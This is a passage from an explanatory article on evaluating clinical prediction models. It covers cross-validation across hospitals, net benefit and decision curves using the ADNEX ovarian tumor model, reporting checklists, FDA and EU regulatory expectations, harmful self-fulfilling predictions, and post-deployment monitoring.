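The model's C-index was 0.13 higher at centers it had never seen than on random patients from the centers it was trained on. A gap that large in this direction should not normally occur. Even at the largest center, which held 41 percent of the patients, the C-index was 0.904 when that center was left out of training. The gap may arise because a test within one center compares only patients whose samples went through similar laboratory procedures, while random folds also compare patients from different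 centers. One of the evaluations may also contain an error. Moayedikia and colleagues regard the small variation between centers as evidence of robust generalizability, but until someone explains the gap, the standard deviation of 0.023 is weak evidence that the model would work at a ninth center.

Internal-external cross-validation also doesn't test the effect of anything the participating hospitals have in common. Hospitals that share data for research tend to be larger and better equipped than others, and a joint study often gives them the same protocol and definitions. A prediction interval calculated from eight specialist centers applies to another specialist center, but not to a rural hospital. If all the hospitals use antibiotic orders as a predictor of sepsis, the AUROC will be inflated at every one, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

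It cannot show the effect of changes over time either, unless the developers also divide the data by period. To match real use more closely, they can train on the earlier years, test on the next one, and then move forward. Holding out each year in turn is less realistic, because training on 2017 and 2019 to predict 2018 uses information that no hospital would have had in 2018. The heart transplant study trained on earlier operations and tested on later ones in a single step, using the operations from 2017 to 2019 only for tuning. Its test therefore covered a shift in practice that random folds would have spread evenly over the training and test patients.

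## What a decision to deploy needs beyond reliability figures

Whether a model is useful depends on the risk at which clinicians would treat, even when its AUROC, AUPRC and calibration stay the same. The model in the two-hospital calibration example has an AUROC of 0.81 and perfect calibration at the hospital that developed it. If the treatment is a cheap and nearly harmless pill, clinicians would give it to anyone with a risk of at least 1 percent. Every patient has a predicted risk of 2 percent or more, so everyone gets the pill with or without the model. If the treatment is dangerous surgery that clinicians would offer only above a risk of 70 percent, no patient qualifies and the model again changes nothing. At a threshold of 15 percent, the model selects 200 of 1,000 patients, 60 of whom have the event, and could be very useful.

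Good results on these measures are therefore not enough to make a model worth using. In the STRATOS guidance, Van Calster and colleagues say it is inappropriate to conclude from good discrimination and calibration that a model can aid decisions about ovarian surgery. That conclusion also requires a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is.

### The threshold as an exchange rate

If 100 patients each have a 10 percent risk and clinicians treat them all, they treat 10 patients who need it and 90 who do not. A clinician whose treatment threshold is 10 percent considers the benefit to the 10 equal to the harm to the 90, and so judges that one unnecessary treatment does a ninth as much harm as treating one case does good. For a threshold t, this ratio of harm to benefit is t/(1 − t). A threshold of 5 percent means accepting up to 19 false positives per true positive, and a threshold of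 40 percent up to three for every two.

Net benefit uses this ratio to put both kinds of result on one scale:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model, shows how it works. Its developers used data from 5,909 women recruited between 1999 and 2012. The 894 women in the validation study joined between 2015 and 2019, and 434 of them had a malignant tumor. At a threshold of 10 percent, ADNEX recommends advanced instead of conservative surgery for 578 women, 414 of whom have cancer. Its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443. Two strategies that need no model provide the comparison:

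| Strategy | Women with cancer who get advanced surgery | Unnecessary advanced operations | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Advanced surgery for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ADNEX misses 20 cancers and spares 296 women an unnecessary operation. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of the 296, which leaves a net gain of 116 avoided operations. That is equivalent to about 130 fewer unnecessary operations per 1,000 women with no additional missed cancers.

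The result depends on the exchange rate between missed cancers and unnecessary operations. If missing a cancer were as bad as 15 unnecessary operations, the 20 missed cancers would slightly outweigh the 296 operations avoided, and advanced surgery for everyone would be better than this use of ADNEX. But the matching threshold would then be about 6 percent, at which ADNEX would probably miss fewer cancers. Since surgeons and patients disagree about the right rate, researchers plot net benefit over a range of thresholds in a decision curve. ADNEX did better than both alternatives at every threshold from 5 to 40 percent, the range clinicians considered reasonable.

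Some developers instead choose the threshold that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this implies the optimal risk threshold equals the prevalence, which would be 49 percent here. A threshold of 49 percent would imply that missing a cancer is about as bad as performing one unnecessary operation, and few surgeons would agree.

Net benefit also shows when poor calibration makes a model harmful. At a threshold of 20 percent, the model in the two-hospital example has a net benefit of 0.025 at the first hospital. At the second hospital, where patients have half the odds of the event, the model still selects 200 patients, but only 38 of them have the event. Its net benefit there is about −0.002, so treating nobody would be slightly better, even though the AUROC is 0.82. After the second hospital corrects the intercept, the model selects only the 50 patients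 at highest risk, and net benefit rises to 0.014.

### How certain a net benefit is

The comparison between ADNEX and operating on everyone should use the interval around the difference in their net benefits, because both net benefits rise when a sample happens to contain more cancers. The 95 percent bootstrap interval for ADNEX's net benefit alone is 0.411 to 0.475. This includes 0.428, the net benefit of operating on everyone, but that does not mean the two strategies are indistinguishable.

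That interval comes from giving each woman a value that compares ADNEX with advanced surgery for everyone. A woman whom ADNEX correctly spares the surgery counts as 1/9, a missed cancer as −1, and any other woman as 0. The mean of these 894 values is 0.014 and its standard error is 0.005, which gives an interval of about 0.004 to 0.025. ADNEX is therefore probably better in patients like these, though the advantage could be small. The interval does not include the spread between settings, so it is of little use for predicting the advantage at a hospital with different patients.

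Statisticians disagree about whether to report confidence intervals for clinical utility. Van Calster and colleagues recommend intervals for other measures where possible, but say that intervals and p-values for clinical utility contradict the principles of decision analysis, although they still report the intervals. A surgeon has to choose how to operate on the next patient, and the better choice is the strategy with the higher expected net benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Requiring significance would favor current practice only because it is current.

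That argument is sound for a choice that cannot wait. But a hospital deciding whether to buy software can usually collect more data first, and installing it costs money. The hospital needs to know whether the apparent gain might disappear in a larger sample, so an interval around the difference is worth reporting.

### What developers should report and what reviewers find

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures and recommend a core set of four results:

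- AUROC
- a smoothed calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the event

For internal validation, they accept a calibration slope in place of the plot. One of their two criteria for a good measure is that the correct risks should get the best expected score. Accuracy fails this test at most clinical thresholds. When they recalibrated ADNEX, its predicted risks moved closer to the observed rates, but at the 10 percent threshold accuracy fell from 79 to 69 percent. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.82 to 0.76, so a developer who relied on either score would have rejected the recalibrated model.

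The TRIPOD reporting checklist helps readers check a study. It treats internal validation as a minimum and, according to Collins and colleagues, requires authors to specify the type of model, every model-building step and the method of internal validation. The 2024 version, TRIPOD+AI, has 27 items, which also cover how authors divided the data, how they measured calibration and clinical utility, and how performance varied between hospitals. Authors who rebalanced their data must describe any recalibration afterward. No item is devoted to individual-level instability, so a paper can satisfy the checklist without an instability plot.

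PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is for judging quality and risk of bias. It has separate questions for developing a model and for evaluating one, so a carefully built model can still get a poor rating for how its developers tested it. Neither tool certifies a model for clinical use. Collins and colleagues warn that the word "validated" wrongly suggests approval, when it may mean only that someone did a validation study, whatever the result.

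Reviews that use these tools find little of the evidence a hospital would need. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies of models for intensive care patients with sepsis:

| Evidence in the study | Studies out of 75 |
|---|---|
| AUROC or equivalent | 64 |
| Explanation of the model's predictions | 64 |
| Calibration | 38 |
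| Decision curve or other evidence of clinical utility | 37 |
| External validation | 27 |
| Prospective evaluation | 3 |

The middle rows use loose criteria. A qualitative statement could count as calibration, and an online calculator as clinical utility. Mazza and colleagues rated 45 of the 75 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of their statistical analysis. In the 17 comparisons they could extract, the AI models' AUROCs exceeded those of conventional severity scores by a median of 0.108. That is a large improvement if it is real, but only three of the studies followed patients forward in time to test a model's performance.

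Findings are similar outside intensive care. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Frailty Prediction and Classification in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, considered only studies with at least 1,000 participants. Of the 14 they found, two had both a low risk of bias and few concerns about applicability. None described how a model was deployed or maintained.

### What regulators accept

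The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical risk models as medical devices. Its most detailed advice on testing them is a non-binding draft from January 2025. In it, the FDA classes training, tuning and what AI developers call "internal testing" as development, and asks manufacturers not to call any of it validation. Cross-validation would therefore count as a description of how the manufacturer built the model, not as proof that it works.

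The FDA wants models validated on data that the developers could not see, generally from hospitals that did not contribute to development. It considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers should set criteria for success in advance, justify the sample size and report results by subgroup, hospital and equipment. Models that predict patients' future outcomes may need calibration and discrimination analyses. The FDA also warns in the draft that the test data may share confounders, such as imaging equipment, with the development data.

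The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority topics. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the only final guidance on AI that the agency's device center issued that year, according to MedTech Dive. It covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a model and gets them authorized in advance, so that it can make them without a new application each time.

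Some risk models are not legally devices, so these expectations don't apply to them. A 2016 law excludes certain decision support software for health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. One factor is urgency. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, quotes the example of software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which remains a regulated device. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for some software that estimates cardiovascular risk from test results, lifestyle and demographic data, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

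The boundary of FDA oversight is still vague. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not explained which decisions are "time critical". The term probably covers decisions prompted by a sepsis alarm but not those based on a ten-year risk calculator. If a model falls outside FDA oversight, its developer could offer it to hospitals with only a five-fold cross-validation as evidence, and the hospital would have to notice what was missing.

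In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and an independent body usually has to review it before sale. Manufacturers must provide a clinical evaluation, justify how much clinical evidence is enough for the intended use, and keep monitoring the product once it is on sale. The regulation sets no minimum AUROC or number of hospitals where a model must be tested.

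The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for AI in devices that need such a review. Under the Act, a validation dataset can be part of the training data, with a "fixed or variable split", which fits cross-validation well. But the purpose of this validation is to tune the model and detect overfitting. The Act separately defines testing data, which is used for an independent evaluation before the product goes on the market. The data must also suit the place and setting where the system is meant to be used, although the Act does not explicitly require data from patients at another hospital. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these obligations, so manufacturers need to check which dates apply to their device.

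### When acting on accurate predictions harms patients

Even a model that predicts well in several hospitals can make care worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with good predicted survival, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

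These patients now die sooner, as the model predicted, so its AUROC goes up. Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors, 70 of whom survive six months, and 100 with fast-growing tumors. In a second example, a model identifies 100 patients at high risk of a heart attack, who then get a preventive drug, and 100 at low risk, 10 of whom have a heart attack.

| Change in treatment | Result among the 100 patients affected | AUROC before | AUROC after |
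|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fast-growing tumors no longer get radiotherapy | Survivors fall from 50 to 20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Patients at high risk of a heart attack start a preventive drug | Heart attacks fall from 30 to 15 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

A hospital that monitored only AUROC would keep the model that caused 30 additional deaths and might withdraw the one that prevented 15 heart attacks. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUROC of harmful models could rise by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

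Calibration does change in both examples. The cancer model predicted that 50 patients with fast-growing tumors would survive, and 20 did, while the heart model predicted 30 heart attacks, and 15 occurred. A calibration check would therefore show that something had changed, but not whether the change was good. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment, either nobody's treatment changed or the changes had no effect on the outcome.

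These results assume a single yes-or-no predictor, a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, and no change in the mix of patients. Few hospitals meet these conditions, so a rise or fall in AUROC cannot by itself identify a harmful model. Even without these assumptions, a risk model predicts outcomes under the care patients used to receive, but a treatment decision depends on how much each patient would gain from treatment.

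Net benefit does not solve this problem, because it usually assumes that treatment helps all true positives about equally. The patients with fast-growing tumors gained far more than the others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's outcome with and without treatment. Building such a model requires either large randomized trials or records that include every important reason doctors treated some patients and not others.

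### From silent running to routine use

A hospital can begin by running the model silently, which means it calculates risks from live records but nobody sees the results. This often exposes problems that are hard to see in historical data. For example, a laboratory result may reach the model hours after the time recorded for it, or a diagnosis code may not exist until the patient goes home. Staff can also count how many alerts they would have received per shift.

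Silent running is also the hospital's best chance to check calibration, because the predictions have not yet influenced anyone's treatment. A hospital that sees 500 eligible patients a month, 10 percent of whom have the event, would collect 200 events in four months and 400 in eight. The hospital would not learn how clinicians respond to the predictions or whether patients benefit.

Answering those questions requires comparing care with and without the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomized trial the best design. Researchers randomly choose which caregivers get access to the model, then compare outcomes between the two groups' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can mislead, because staffing, other treatments and the patients may also have changed.

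One large evaluation came fairly close to this design without randomizing. In 2020, Gabriel Escobar and co-workers reported on a model that warns of deterioration in hospital patients. The American health system Kaiser Permanente had introduced it in stages at 19 hospitals. Specially trained nurses reviewed the alerts remotely and contacted the hospital when necessary. The comparison group were patients whose risk would have triggered an alert, but whose hospital had not yet activated the system. There were 15,487 hospital stays with alerts and 28,462 without. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days was 16 percent lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95 percent confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

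That result is much stronger evidence for deployment than any AUROC, but it reflects the combined work of the model, the nurses and the response teams, so a hospital that installed only the software could not expect the same reduction. Without randomization, other differences between the hospitals or periods may also explain part of the reduction.

The hospital needs rules for when to investigate, update or withdraw the model after deployment, and it should write them before seeing the results. The rules have to allow for chance. If the calibrated model in the running example is used on 200 patients a month, the O:E ratio will fall between about 0.63 and 1.37 in 95 percent of months even when nothing is wrong. Over a year, the range narrows to about 0.89 to 1.11. A rule that triggered an update whenever the monthly ratio left the range 0.9 to 1.1 would mostly respond to chance variation.

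Updating the model can do harm if the hospital ignores the effect of treatment. In the heart attack example, retraining on the new records would lower the predicted risk of the high-risk patients from 30 to 15 percent. With a treatment threshold of 20 percent, these patients would stop getting the drug, and their risk would return to 30 percent. Monitoring therefore has to track who was treated and what happened to them, as well as the model's accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize the FDA and the European Medicines Agency for focusing their monitoring advice on predictive performance.

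### How much evidence to demand first

Every step takes time, and patients go without a useful model in the meantime. Trials are particularly slow. A trial that randomized individual patients would need about 27,000 to detect a fall in mortality from 10 to 9 percent with 80 percent power. Randomizing wards of 500 patients could raise that to about 160,000, even if patients on the same ward were only slightly more alike than others (an intraclass correlation of 0.01). No hospital could do this for each of its models, and a trial of one version may be out of date by the time it ends. If ADNEX is as useful elsewhere as in its validation study, each year of delay means about 130 avoidable operations for every 1,000 women.

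In 2023 Alexey Youssef and co-workers proposed replacing external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and repeats the test at intervals. Van Calster and colleagues cite the proposal as part of an unresolved debate about how to deal with differences between hospitals. Its advantage is that it measures performance where the model will be used. Good results at three other hospitals still leave a wide prediction interval for performance at a fourth. Running the model silently at the fourth hospital for a few months can largely establish whether its predicted risks are accurate there.

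Local validation works less well in small hospitals. A hospital with 20 events a year would need ten years to collect 200, by which time its patients and treatments would have changed. It has to rely mainly on results from similar hospitals and use its own data to detect large errors, such as an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.4. If hospitals stopped sharing external results, each would have to discover on its own that a model was bad. Repeated local tests of accuracy would not detect a harmful self-fulfilling prediction.

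It is more reasonable to match the evidence required to what the model will do than to require every step for every model. Silent running takes few enough resources to require of almost any model that uses live records. A model that only prompts a nurse to look at a patient sooner could then be used with close monitoring, if the number of alerts is manageable. A model that leads doctors to withhold an effective treatment should have a trial first, because its accuracy could keep improving while patients got worse.
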